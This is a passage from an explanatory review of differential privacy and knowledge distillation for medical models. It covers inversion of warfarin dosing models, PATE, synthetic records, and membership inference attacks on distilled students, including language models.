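An image classifier consists of an encoder and a final layer, which turns the encoder's output into predictions. In *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis*, Tayebi Arasteh, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private training damages the encoder or the final layer. They trained both parts with DP-SGD, froze the encoder, then trained a new final layer without noise. The table gives AUROCs on a Spanish collection of chest X-rays.

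| Starting point | No privacy | Private network | Private encoder, new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (ε = 1.0) | 0.888 | 0.745 | 0.825 |
| Web images (ε = 0.7) | 0.895 | 0.756 | 0.816 |
| Chest X-rays (ε = 0.7) | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.872 |

The new final layer recovered about half of the loss, so much of the information needed for a diagnosis was still in the encoder's output. The private final layer had not learned to use it well. The problem was greatest for pneumonia, where the new layer raised the AUROC by about 0.1 from every starting point.

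Hospitals can't use this method as it stands, because the new final layer was trained without differential privacy and could leak information about its training patients. Developers would have to train that layer with noise too, and the researchers leave measuring the resulting loss of accuracy to future work. Still, the result suggests that better training methods could recover some accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee.

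The ε values in this experiment may also be slightly too low, because the researchers count the privacy loss only up to the version of the network they selected. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues explain that if developers choose the best version after training ends, the guarantee should cover the whole run.

### When noise makes a drug dose dangerous

Fredrikson and colleagues measured how much differential privacy harmed simulated patients, as well as its effect on prediction errors. They trained warfarin models on 2,644 patients from the international warfarin dataset, with and without differential privacy. They then tested whether an attacker could infer a patient's genotype from each model and whether the model's doses were safe.

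In the model inversion attack described earlier, the attacker guesses the genotype t with the highest score:

score(t) = Σ π(y, f(x)) · p(x₁) · p(x₂) · …,

where the sum covers all candidate records x that have genotype t and match the known facts. Here y is the patient's stable dose and f(x) is the dose that the model predicts. The function π gives the probability of a true dose of y when the model predicts f(x), and each p is how common a value is in the population.

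For example, suppose two genotypes are equally common and the model predicts 21 mg a week for one and 42 mg for the other, with errors that have a standard deviation of 14 mg. If a patient's stable dose is 21 mg, the first genotype is about three times as likely as the second, so the attacker can be 75% confident that the patient has it. If privacy noise changes the two predictions to 30 and 33 mg, the attacker's confidence falls to 54%, but the predicted dose is 9 mg too high for a typical patient with the first genotype and 9 mg too low for one with the second.

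With ordinary models, the attacker guessed the VKORC1 genotype correctly for up to 58% of patients. A model trained specifically to predict the genotype from the same information was only about 5% more accurate. For the other gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than always guessing the most common genotype, which was right about 75% of the time.

The researchers tested two private methods at ε values from 0.25 to 100. One added noise to the equation used to fit a linear model. The other used noisy counts to produce an artificial dataset, on which anyone could then fit a model. With the private linear models, an ε of 1 or less largely stopped the attack. At ε = 1, the attack was only about 5% more accurate than guessing the most common VKORC1 genotype, and it worked no better on patients in the training data than on others. At ε = 5, it again worked better on training patients, and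 by ε = 20 the models leaked nearly as much as ordinary ones.

The artificial datasets leaked more about VKORC1 at every ε, although their formal guarantee was the same. In some cases, the attacker was right about 63% of the time. Therefore, ε does not indicate how well an attacker can infer a particular attribute.

To measure the medical effects, the researchers simulated a 90-day clinical trial with patients drawn from 853 records held out from training. They compared three ways to choose the first dose. The standard group received 10 mg a day for two days, whatever their genotype. The second group received doses based on an ordinary genetic model, and the third received doses based on a private one. In all three groups, simulated doctors then adjusted the dose after blood tests.

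A separate model of how the body processes warfarin predicted how quickly each patient's blood would clot. The researchers combined these predictions with published figures to estimate the risks of stroke, bleeding and death.

At an ε of 5 or less, the private models generally made these outcomes more likely than the standard fixed dose did. The risk rose to as much as 1.26 times that of fixed dosing, even though doctors corrected the doses after the first two days. The private models reduced some risks only at an ε of 20 or more, which gave little protection against inversion. The fixed dose was therefore safer than the models with strict guarantees, and it was also more private because it didn't use anyone's genotype.

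This was a simulation, and the relative risk does not show how many additional patients would have been harmed. The result also depended on the two private methods tested. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) used the same warfarin data to test another method, which limits how much any one patient can change the model during training and then adds noise to the finished coefficients. Because each patient had little effect, the model needed little noise. It remained accurate even at ε = 0.1, which lowered the risk to patients.

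However, the better private models were also more vulnerable to inversion, because they captured the relation between genotype and dose more accurately and the attack uses that relation. The earlier models had protected genotypes mainly through their inaccuracy rather than their formal guarantee.

### Why inversion can survive a strict guarantee

For an attacker who tries to guess a patient's genotype, differential privacy guarantees that

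Pr[correct guess, with her record] ≤ e^ε · Pr[correct guess, without her record] + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much a patient's participation can help an attacker, but not how often the attacker could guess correctly without her record. Suppose an attacker would be right about a patient 54% of the time if she never took part. With ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ, her participation can raise this to at most 60%.

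Such an attacker relies on the general relation between genotype and dose, which any useful dosing model has to describe. Fredrikson and colleagues cite Cormode, who used differentially private query answers to build a classifier that accurately predicted a sensitive attribute.

Fredrikson and colleagues cite work by Kifer and Machanavajjhala showing that differential privacy may not even hide all evidence of a person's participation when records are correlated. This could matter for genetic data, because relatives share genes. If a woman's record is removed, her siblings' records can still reveal information about her.

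A patient who wants to hide her genotype therefore needs some other protection. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest strictly controlling who can use a model when accuracy and privacy conflict directly. A clinic could, for example, keep the dosing model on its own system and withhold patients' stable doses. This would make inversion harder for outsiders, but the clinic could still infer the genotype.

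## Can a teacher that has seen private records train a student that has not?

A teacher trained on private records can pass on much of its ability to a student that never receives them. In one study of cancer records, students trained only on a teacher's labels for another hospital's text were about as accurate as the teacher. But the teacher's predictions may reveal information about the private records. A formal guarantee against this requires adding noise, which has usually reduced accuracy much more in medical experiments.

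### What passes from teacher to student

Unlike Celik and colleagues' method, the designs in the table are meant to protect the patients whose records trained the teacher. They differ in what the student receives and where they add noise, if they add any.

| What the student receives | Where developers add noise | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher's predictions on public records | Nowhere | No |
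| The winning class when many teachers vote on public records | The vote counts | Yes |
| The average of several teachers' internal features for public images | The average | Yes, if ε counts every image |
| Synthetic records from a generator | The generator's training | Yes |
| Synthetic records and a classifier's scores for them | The training of both teachers | Yes |

A guarantee for the teacher's output also covers the student, because of a property of differential privacy called post-processing. Let M be the private procedure and g any later step that uses M's output but no private records, such as training a student. For any set S of possible students, let T be the set of outputs of M that g turns into a student in S. Then

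Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ = e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

The student therefore has the same ε and δ as the teacher's output. If g involves randomness, as training usually does, the inequality holds for each possible random draw and so also on average. The guarantee no longer applies if the developers use the private records again, for example to choose the student's settings. It also doesn't protect people in the public records, from which the student learns directly.

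### Labels on public hospital text

Hospitals usually record whether a patient's cancer has grown or responded to treatment only in free text. Researchers who want to link these outcomes to tumour genetics need models to extract them from the text, but privacy rules have kept hospitals from sharing models trained on their own notes. In *Shareable artificial intelligence to extract cancer outcomes from electronic health records*, Kehl, Jee and colleagues (2024) used distillation to produce models that the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston could share.

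The researchers first trained two teachers on hand-labelled Dana-Farber records. They trained one on imaging reports to predict the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the report described cancer, whether the cancer had progressed and whether it had spread to the brain. They trained the other on oncologists' notes to predict the answers to three questions. The labelled data comprised 37,274 reports from 3,213 patients and 39,191 notes from 3,588 patients, and they used 80% of it for training.

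The teachers then labelled documents from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified collection from another Boston hospital that approved researchers can obtain. These documents were 217,642 imaging reports and 141,377 discharge summaries that mentioned cancer. For each question, the teacher gave its log odds, a score reflecting its confidence. The students had the same design as the teachers but had not been trained on Dana-Farber's records. They learned to reproduce the teachers' scores from the MIMIC-IV text.

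Finally, the researchers sent the students to Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York, which tested them on 24,472 of its own imaging reports and 40,701 of its own oncologists' notes. The AUROC was above 0.90 for every question at both hospitals. The imaging student transferred somewhat better than the notes student, judging by F1 and a related measure. Kehl and colleagues suggest this is partly because the public imaging reports resembled Dana-Farber's more closely than discharge summaries resemble oncologists' notes.

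The method also worked for predicting survival from a single imaging report. The c-index, the equivalent of the AUROC for survival times, was 0.76 for the teacher at Dana-Farber and for the student at both hospitals.

A private teacher is unnecessary if a general language model can label the public text just as well. Kehl and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3-70B label 20,000 documents of each type. On oncologists' notes from Dana-Farber, the student trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.86 for progression and 0.83 for response, but only 0.48 for whether the patient had cancer. The comparison somewhat favours the private teachers, because they gave detailed scores while Llama gave yes-or-no labels. Newer models would probably do better than Llama-3, which dates from 2024.

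The privacy evidence is much weaker than the accuracy evidence. To demonstrate a leak, the researchers overfitted a teacher to 100 notes. They trained an attack model to distinguish those notes from 100 others, using the teacher's scores and the true labels. On the 80 notes held back for testing, the attack had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.59 to 0.82).

The same attack on a student of that teacher scored 0.55, close to chance. But this student had failed to learn and gave the same answers for every document, so its scores could not reveal anything about particular notes. The researchers did not report an attack on the accurate students that they shared with New York, or on the teachers that trained them. Their method adds no noise, so it has no formal privacy guarantee either. They also chose the students' settings by testing them on private Dana-Farber notes, which may leak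 some further information, though probably not much.

### When the public text is a poor match

Label transfer works much less well when the public text differs from the private text. In *Privacy-Preserving Knowledge Transfer through Partial Parameter Sharing*, Youssef, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) trained a teacher on 4,633 extracts from clinical notes to classify how a summary of the patient's condition related to a treatment plan for one problem. The teacher then labelled 11,232 pairs of short medical sentences from a different task, and a student learned from those labels.

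The teacher had an F1 of 76.9 out of 100 on new clinical extracts, but the student scored 27.1. Always choosing the most common class would have scored 11.2. The researchers then copied some of the teacher's 12 layers into the student and trained the student's other layers on the public sentences. The student's score rose to 39.0 with three copied layers and 59.3 with six.

Copying the teacher's layers into the student recovers accuracy but gives up some of the separation between the student and the private records, because those layers learned directly from the records. The researchers tested an attack that tried to distinguish 100 real training extracts from altered versions with diseases, drugs or tests replaced. The attack was right 67% of the time with the teacher and 55% to 57% with the students.

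The attack's scores on the students are close to the 50% expected from guessing, but it used only the network's final layer. Someone who received the student could also examine the copied layers. The attack may also have partly detected implausible combinations of diseases and drugs rather than memorized notes, since it scored 56% even on the student with no copied layers.

### The votes of many teachers

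Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) adds the missing guarantee. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, split the private records into separate groups and train one teacher on each. All the teachers then vote on how to label a public record. A computer adds random noise to the number of votes for each class and releases only the winner:

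label(x) = the class j with the largest nⱼ(x) + noiseⱼ.

Here nⱼ(x) is the number of teachers that voted for class j. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ, so a smaller γ (gamma) means more noise.

Each record belongs to only one group, so changing it can alter only one teacher's vote. This is true even if that teacher has memorized the record, so developers can use any type of model as a teacher. Putting all of a patient's records in the same group extends the protection from single records to whole patients.

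Suppose 100 teachers vote on whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, and the noise has a scale of 20. If the leading answer is ahead by g votes, the chance that the noise makes the other answer win is

(2 + γg) / (4 · e^(γg)).

The table shows what happens when the teachers mostly agree and when they are split.

| Votes for and against pneumonia | Chance of releasing "pneumonia" | Chance if one teacher switches to "no" |
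|---|---|---|
| 95 to 5 | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| 52 to 48 | 55.0% | 52.5% |

Agreement among the teachers improves both accuracy and privacy, because the noise then rarely changes the answer and one patient's record hardly affects how likely that answer is. If the teachers are split, the label is barely better than a random guess and reveals more about individual records.

Whatever the votes, each answer has an ε of at most 2γ, which is 0.1 here. Papernot and colleagues give a bound for the total after T answers:

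ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ · √(2T · ln(1/δ)).

The total ε is about 15.7 for 500 answers and a δ of 1 in 100,000. A more precise calculation uses agreement among the teachers and can give a much lower total, but that total depends on the private votes, so publishing it can leak information. The researchers describe how to add noise to the published ε but did not do so in their experiments.

The growing total is one reason to train a student, which needs only a fixed number of answers, instead of letting doctors query the teachers. A later version, *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018), also limits the number of queries by labelling only some of the public records and letting the student learn from the rest without labels. Developers can use even less of the privacy budget by withholding an answer when too few teachers agree. This check needs noise too, because whether the teachers agree depends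 on the private records.

PATE also withholds the detailed probabilities that make ordinary distillation effective. In a test on photographs of house numbers, students that learned from the teachers' combined probabilities were slightly more accurate than students that learned only from the winning class. Papernot and colleagues judged the improvement too small to justify revealing so much more about the private records.

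### PATE on medical data

Papernot and colleagues tested PATE on records of patients with diabetes, predicting whether each would return to hospital within 30 days. They divided 34,104 records among 250 teachers, about 136 each, and trained the student on 500 private labels. The student classified 93.94% of new cases correctly with an ε of 1.44, compared with 93.81% for a model trained without privacy protection.

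The result is hard to interpret, although it appears to show privacy with no loss of accuracy. The researchers say they balanced the two outcomes, in which case guessing would be right half the time. But they report neither the balance among the test patients nor an AUROC. If about 94% of those patients had the same outcome, a model that always predicted that outcome would do as well.

The low ε of 1.44 raises the same question. If the noise had a scale of 20, as in the researchers' other experiments, the general formula would give the 15.7 calculated above, so the lower total implies that the teachers nearly always agreed strongly. Perhaps they agreed because readmission was easy to predict from 18 features, or because most teachers predicted the same outcome for almost everyone.

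Chest X-rays are harder because one image can show several conditions. In *Private Multi-Winner Voting for Machine Learning*, Dziedzic, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2022) have the teachers vote on each condition separately, and every extra vote uses more of the privacy budget. They also tested voting on whole combinations of conditions, which can work better when conditions often occur together but tolerated less noise before the labels became inaccurate.

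On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, separate votes on 11 conditions had an average AUROC of 0.68 at an ε of 20. That AUROC is poor, and an ε of 20 gives very little formal protection, since e^ε is then about 485 million. The AUROC is also for the voted labels, before a student has been trained on them.

Part of the problem is that PATE needs many teachers, but each one trains on only a fraction of the data. On PadChest, another X-ray collection, Dziedzic and colleagues could train only ten teachers before they became too inaccurate. With ten teachers, a moderate amount of noise can change the result of even a unanimous vote.

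PATE did better on everyday photographs with 20 possible labels, where the student's AUROC at an ε of 10 was 0.85, compared with 0.68 for DP-SGD and 0.97 without privacy. PATE's student used public images that DP-SGD did not, which may explain part of its advantage. Mohammadi and colleagues also report that PATE was more accurate than DP-SGD in medical studies, particularly those that generated synthetic data, when ε was small and the records could be divided among teachers.

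These guarantees depend on correct software, and the ε reported by a faulty program is a poor measure of how well patients are protected. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (2024) examined six versions of a program that uses PATE's teachers to train a generator of synthetic records. In one version, a coding error gave every teacher the same group of records and left the rest unused. In another, every teacher eventually saw all the data, so one patient could influence every vote. That version also miscalculated the privacy loss.

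A method can also resemble PATE without having its privacy guarantee. *Private Ensembles, Public Confidence* describes an autism screening tool whose teachers learn from separate groups of questionnaire answers. The tool replaces PATE's noisy vote count with a mechanism based on RSA encryption, which doesn't limit what the winning answer reveals.

### Sharing features between hospitals

Hospitals that want to collaborate could each train one teacher, but PATE works badly with so few votes. If three hospitals' teachers all agree and the noise has a scale of 20, the wrong answer still wins 46% of the time. *CANAL* (Butt, Feng and Tian, 2026) has the teachers share richer information instead. Its models outline lesions in medical images, a task called segmentation.

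The hospital that wants to train the student supplies images that need no privacy protection. Each teacher converts every image into internal features. A trusted party limits the size of these features, averages them across the hospitals, and adds noise to the average. The student learns both from these noisy features, which it tries to match, and from correct outlines of the lesions.

The features come in separate channels, and some matter more than others for finding the lesion. CANAL adds less noise to the important ones. If s is a channel's importance, measured by how strongly changes in it affect the teacher's error, the best amount of noise is proportional to

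1 / s^(1/4).

A channel that is 16 times as important as another therefore gets half as much noise. The developers calculate importance using teachers trained on private records, so they set aside part of the privacy budget for this calculation.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. They trained three teachers on separate parts of each dataset.

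| Images | Equal noise, ε = 1 | CANAL, ε = 1 | Equal noise, ε = 8 | CANAL, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy | 69.4% | 70.8% | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Breast ultrasound | 59.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% | 67.0% |
| Skin lesions | 82.8% | 83.1% | 83.9% | 84.5% |

CANAL improved the score in every test, but by less than two percentage points. The study gives no score for a student trained without teachers. Since the student also learned from correct outlines, the results don't establish that it gained anything from the other hospitals.

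A membership inference attack on the shared features for skin lesions had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 without noise, but about 0.5, no better than chance, with noise at an ε of 2 or 8. An attack that tried to reconstruct the images from their features also failed once the researchers added noise.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than the reported ε suggests. Butt and colleagues count the privacy loss from releasing features for only one image, arguing that each patient contributes one release. But a patient whose record trained a teacher can influence that teacher's features for every image the student's hospital supplies. By the study's own formulas, releasing features for 1,000 images at a stated ε of 2 would give a total ε of about 124. The failed attacks are evidence of some protection, but they can't replace a strong formal guarantee.

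### Synthetic records

When no suitable public records exist, a generator trained on private data can produce artificial ones for the student. But generators can also memorize patients' records. *Privacy Distillation* (Fernandez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by filtering the generator's output. The method is unrelated to Celik and colleagues' work on warfarin, despite its name.

The researchers trained a first generator on real chest X-rays and the written conclusions of their radiology reports. It produced about ten artificial X-rays for each report. A separate network, which was 99% accurate at detecting whether two real X-rays came from the same patient, compared each artificial image with the real one from that report. The researchers discarded any apparent matches and kept the remaining image that best fitted the text. They then trained a second generator only on the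 selected images, and the hospital could share this second generator.

According to the study, this reduced the risk of re-identification while keeping the artificial images useful for training a diagnostic model. But an image could pass the filter if it resembled a patient other than the one whose report had prompted it. Fernandez and colleagues also measured the remaining risk with the same kind of network that did the filtering, so the test could miss clues that the filter had missed. Neither generator was trained with the noise needed for differential privacy, and the filter used the real X-rays, so the method has no formal privacy guarantee.

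### Four ways to train a diagnosis coder

Developers can get a privacy guarantee by training the generator with DP-SGD, as Dufour and Duncan (2025) did in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*. They compared four ways to train a model that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The data came from MIMIC-III and included 44,778 training notes. The model chose from the 50 most common codes, and each note had 4.5 of them on average.

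All four final models had the same design, with one billion parameters (adjustable weights), of which the researchers trained only a small added set. The first model learned from the real notes without privacy protection, and the second learned from them with DP-SGD. The third learned from 44,778 synthetic notes and their codes. A generator with three billion parameters wrote these notes to match given codes, after learning from the real notes with DP-SGD.

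The fourth method, distillation, also used a private generator, but a second private teacher scored how likely each code was for each synthetic note. The student learned to reproduce those scores. Because both teachers learned from the same patients, each could use only half the privacy budget. The table gives F1 scores that pool the decisions for all 50 codes.

| Training method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 |
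|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes with DP-SGD | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 |
| Synthetic notes and codes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 |
| Distillation with synthetic notes | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 |

Without privacy, the F1 was 0.521. Of the private methods, distillation did best at ε = 4 and 6, but direct training did best at ε = 2, where each teacher model used for distillation had an ε of only 1. The researchers ran each experiment once, so small differences, such as 0.289 versus 0.279, could be due to chance.

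The synthetic notes in the third method often failed to match the codes they were supposed to illustrate. A note written for a patient with heart failure might never mention the condition. This mismatch is a more likely cause of the method's poor results than the quality of the notes, which Dufour and Duncan blame. The distilled student learned from notes written by a generator with an even smaller privacy budget, yet at ε = 6 it scored 0.330, compared with 0.222 for the third method. In distillation, the second teacher scores what the note actually contains, which can correct such mismatches.

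Distillation's advantage over direct training probably comes from the larger teacher. At an ε of 2, the three-billion-parameter teacher scored 0.282, while the smaller model trained directly scored 0.258. At an ε of 3, the teacher scored 0.321, which was better than the smaller model at an ε of 6. The students scored about the same as their teachers. A hospital that could run the larger model might therefore do better to skip the generator and use the whole privacy budget on the classifier, though the researchers didn't test this. Distillation's practical benefit is a model that takes 13 milliseconds per note instead of 36 and needs about half the memory.

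None of the private models was good enough for practical use. The eight most common codes account for about 1.84 of the 4.5 codes in an average training note. Assigning those eight to every patient without reading anything would give an F1 of about

2 × 1.84 / (8 + 4.5) = 0.29.

Only the distilled and directly trained models at ε = 6 clearly beat this. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the models, because the researchers may have chosen the thresholds for assigning codes to suit another measure. They also gave the models only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each note, about 17% of its length, which presumably lowered every score, including that of the model trained without privacy.

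### What the noise bought

Dufour and Duncan measured the privacy gain by training an attacker to distinguish 5,586 training notes from 5,586 others, using features of each model's output such as its error and confidence. The attack had an AUROC of 0.565 on the model without privacy and between 0.485 and 0.512 on the private ones. At ε = 6, distillation lowered the F1 score by 37% to prevent an attack that was only slightly better than chance on the model without privacy.

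The attack may understate the risk because it used only the model's output, and the researchers did not test whether anyone could extract text or infer a patient's attributes. Differential privacy also limits attacks that nobody has tried, which is its main advantage over an unprotected model that resists one test. But the guarantee covers each note separately, so it is weaker for patients with several hospital stays.

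The attack is also too weak to help a hospital choose an ε. Raising ε from 2 to 6 increased distillation's F1 from 0.217 to 0.330 without making the attack noticeably more successful. However, it also weakens the privacy guarantee, because e^ε rises from about 7 to about 400.

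## Can the student still leak the teacher's data?

A student model can reveal which records its teacher learned from, even if the student never received them. It usually reveals less than the teacher does, but some records get almost no protection. Weak attacks can miss most of this leak. In a test on medical questions, the only defence that made a strong attack no better than chance also removed nearly all the benefit of training.

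### How a record reaches a student that never saw it

A student can reveal a record from the teacher's training data without ever seeing it. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) explains that a training record changes the teacher's predictions for other inputs, and the student copies those predictions.

Suppose a hospital's data include one 30-year-old whose chest pain came from a torn aorta. Training on her record might raise the teacher's estimate of the risk of a tear in other young patients with chest pain from 1% to 4%. A student that learns from the teacher's predictions for another hospital's young patients will also estimate about 4%. Someone who knows what the student would estimate with and without her record can then infer that it was in the data.

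With linear models, distillation may give no protection. If a teacher's dosing formula has ten coefficients, its predictions for ten sufficiently varied public patients determine all ten exactly. A linear student fitted to those predictions is identical to the teacher and leaks everything the teacher leaks.

Jagielski and colleagues demonstrated the effect in neural networks with a photograph of a red parrot. Using only predictions for ten other photographs, their attack could tell whether the parrot was in the teacher's training data 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the ten photographs showed birds. The others had similar red colours, which the teacher had come to associate slightly with birds because of the parrot.

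In principle, the student can't leak more about the private records than the teacher does, because everything it learns about them comes from the teacher's predictions.

### How much protection distillation gives

Jagielski and colleagues were the first to test this leak systematically. They used small photographs, Wikipedia text, shopping records and Texas hospital discharge records. Each teacher and its student had separate training data, with 20,000 records each for the hospital data. To guess whether a teacher had trained on a particular record, the attack compared its student's output with the outputs of similar students, some of whose teachers had trained on that record. The researchers repeated this on more than 1,000 models to measure how often the attack was right about each record.

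Distillation made the attack less accurate on average, but the benefit varied widely between records. For 5% of the hospital records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 4 percentage points. For the same share of shopping records and photographs, it fell by less than 5 and 8 points respectively. These figures suggest that a small minority of records remained nearly as vulnerable as before, although Jagielski and colleagues describe it as a large fraction. Records that were easiest to detect in the teacher also tended to be easiest to detect in the student. A hospital that reports only the average risk could therefore overlook the few patients whom distillation hardly protects.

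The leak was greatest when the teacher's and student's data were similar. The researchers had removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the photographs before the main test. When they put them back, the attack became more accurate for private photographs that had a near-duplicate in the student's data. The same could happen if a patient was treated at both the hospital that trained the teacher and the one that supplied the public records. Developers can reduce this risk by removing public records that closely match private ones.

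Distillation did little to protect the student's own training records. This matters for Celik and colleagues' privacy distillation because its student learns from the disclosed features of earlier patients. When Jagielski and colleagues trained students on the same photographs as their teachers, giving more weight to the teacher's predictions (a higher imitation parameter λ) made the attack slightly more successful.

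### Language models

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, tested six ways of distilling language models. They divided 11,000 written instructions and answers equally between teachers and students. The best attack on each teacher had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. One of the stronger attacks on the students had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method.

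Smaller students leaked less but were also less capable. The largest student of one teacher kept 98% of the teacher's performance and the smallest kept 83%, while the average attack AUROC was about 11% lower for the smallest. Training students on text they had written themselves made them leak more. As the share of this text rose from 0% to 100%, the AUROC of the strongest attacks rose from 0.69 to 0.76 for one student and from 0.76 to 0.83 for another.

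*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) compares attacks on 12 pairs of existing teachers and students. Overall, the attacks were about as accurate on students as on teachers, and most differences were not statistically significant. Seven of the ten significant differences favoured the teacher. The researchers conclude that students protect training records less well than their teachers do, even when overall attack accuracy is similar.

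Their main example does not establish this. They compared an eight-billion-parameter Llama teacher with a three-billion-parameter student. When the attack classified a text correctly for only one model, that model was the student if the text was training data and the teacher if it was not. The same pattern would appear if the attack simply labelled more texts as training data when applied to the student. Its accuracy was 49.9% for the teacher and 51.8% for the student, close to guessing for both. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for these labels at random, which made them largely arbitrary.

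In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tested for a different kind of leak and got a more reassuring result. They gave models the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 exactly. A distilled student did so for 0.07% of texts, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size with ordinary training and 0.33% for the teacher. Of the 1,955 texts that the teacher had memorized but the ordinary model had not, the student had memorized only 18, even though it had trained on the same texts as the teacher.

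These results are compatible, because detecting that a record was in the training data takes much less memorization than reproducing it. Zhang and colleagues found that the two risks can move in opposite directions across tasks. Membership attacks worked best on creative writing and open-ended questions, while students copied the most text in classification and in questions with a supplied passage. So even if a hospital finds no copied notes in a student's output, an attacker may still be able to tell whose records were in the training data.

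Less evidence comes from real clinical text. Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, trained models on hospital notes and measured how much more often an attack flagged training text than other text. The difference was up to 7 percentage points for the leakiest model and about 2 for the smallest, DistilBERT. Patients with rarer diseases may have been more vulnerable. DistilBERT was distilled from a general language model, but here it was trained directly on the notes, so the result does not show whether a teacher model trained on patient records leaks them through its student.

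*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek and Yun, 2025) also found a limited but measurable leak in a model that answers questions about health records. Both studies relied mainly on simple attacks, which may have missed much of the leak.

### Learning from a teacher that sees the answer

In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer to a question and the teacher scores each word as a possible continuation. In a newer version, the teacher also sees a reference answer as privileged information. For example, a hospital could give the teacher a specialist's confidential comments on a case while the student sees only the case description.

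At each position in the answer, the simplest version of training reduces the quantity

Σ_w q(w | x, r, y) · log [q(w | x, r, y) / p(w | x, y)].

Here x is the question, r is the reference answer, and y is the words the student has written so far. The sum covers every possible next word w. The teacher's probability for w is q and the student's is p. The quantity is zero when the two probabilities are equal for every word.

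Suppose the student has generated "The most likely diagnosis is" and assigns a 20% probability to a torn aorta and 80% to a heart attack. The teacher, which has the reference answer in its input, assigns 70% to the tear and 30% to the heart attack. The quantity is about 0.58. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the reference answer influences every correction even though the student never receives it as input.

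In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such students reveal their training records. For the medical test, they trained five small students on thousands of multiple-choice exam questions, whose reference answers included a written explanation and the correct option. For each student, they tried to distinguish 512 training records from 512 others.

The new attack uses answers that the student writes after training. It checks whether the student gives some words a higher probability than any of eight comparison models trained without the record. The table compares this attack with a simple one, which measures only how well the student predicts the reference answer, and with the best of 12 earlier attacks on each student. The last column gives the share of training records that the new attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the records not used in training.

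| Student | Simple attack, AUROC | Best earlier attack, AUROC | New attack, AUROC | Identified at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.553 | 0.740 | 0.966 | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.552 | 0.649 | 0.848 | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.542 | 0.637 | 0.868 | 51.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.837 | 46.1% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.530 | 0.565 | 0.826 | 35.0% |

The records were public exam questions. Real patient notes are longer and more repetitive, and many describe the same patient, so the leak from them could be larger or smaller.

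The students were also trained on the questions, though not on the reference answers. The attack detects whether a whole record was in the training data, so part of the signal may come from the question rather than the reference answer. Researchers would have to compare students trained on the same questions with and without the reference answers to separate the two.

The attacker needs considerable knowledge and access. In the main test, the attacker had the question and its reference answer, knew the training method, and could use the original student, the teacher and similar data to train the comparison models. The attacker could also see the student's probability for each word. A hospital employee or research partner might have this much access, but most users of a clinical chatbot would not.

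The attack still worked when the probabilities were hidden. Lu and colleagues adapted it to use only the student's words, and its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.85 on the medical questions. This version typically needed thousands of queries per record, so limiting queries might make it harder. Comparison models trained on artificial questions also worked for medicine, so keeping similar data private may not be enough.

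### Why weak attacks understate the leak

A developer who ran only the simple attack would have seen AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.55 and might have concluded that the students were nearly safe. The attack missed the leak because it examines the students' predictions of the reference answer. These students learn to change how they write their own answers, not to reproduce the reference answer, so those predictions contain little trace of training.

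The choice of text mattered more than the new scoring method. One of the earlier attacks had an AUROC of 0.740 on the first student when it used the reference answer. When the researchers applied it to the student's new answers instead, its AUROC rose to 0.949, close to the new attack's 0.966. On the last student, the same change raised its AUROC from 0.496 to 0.784.

The weak attacks on Kehl and colleagues' cancer models and Dufour and Duncan's unprotected diagnosis coder may have missed leaks in the same way.

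AUROC can also hide a serious risk to a few patients. Suppose an attack identifies 10% of training records with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUROC is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55,

which looks close to chance. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it identifies about 11% of training records, compared with 1% for guessing. The measure at 1% false alarms shows how many people an attacker could identify with few mistakes. The last two students in the table have similar AUROCs, 0.837 and 0.826, but the attack identified 46% of records for one and 35% for the other.

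How much an attacker can trust a match also depends on the share of candidates that were in the training data. For the first student, the attack correctly flagged about 379 of the 512 training records and wrongly flagged about five other records, so nearly 99% of its flags were correct. If only 100 of 10,000 candidates had been in the data, it would have flagged 74 of them and 99 others, so only 43% of its flags would have been correct. An attacker who already suspects that a particular patient took part can therefore be more confident in a match than one who tests everyone in a city.

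### What the defences cost

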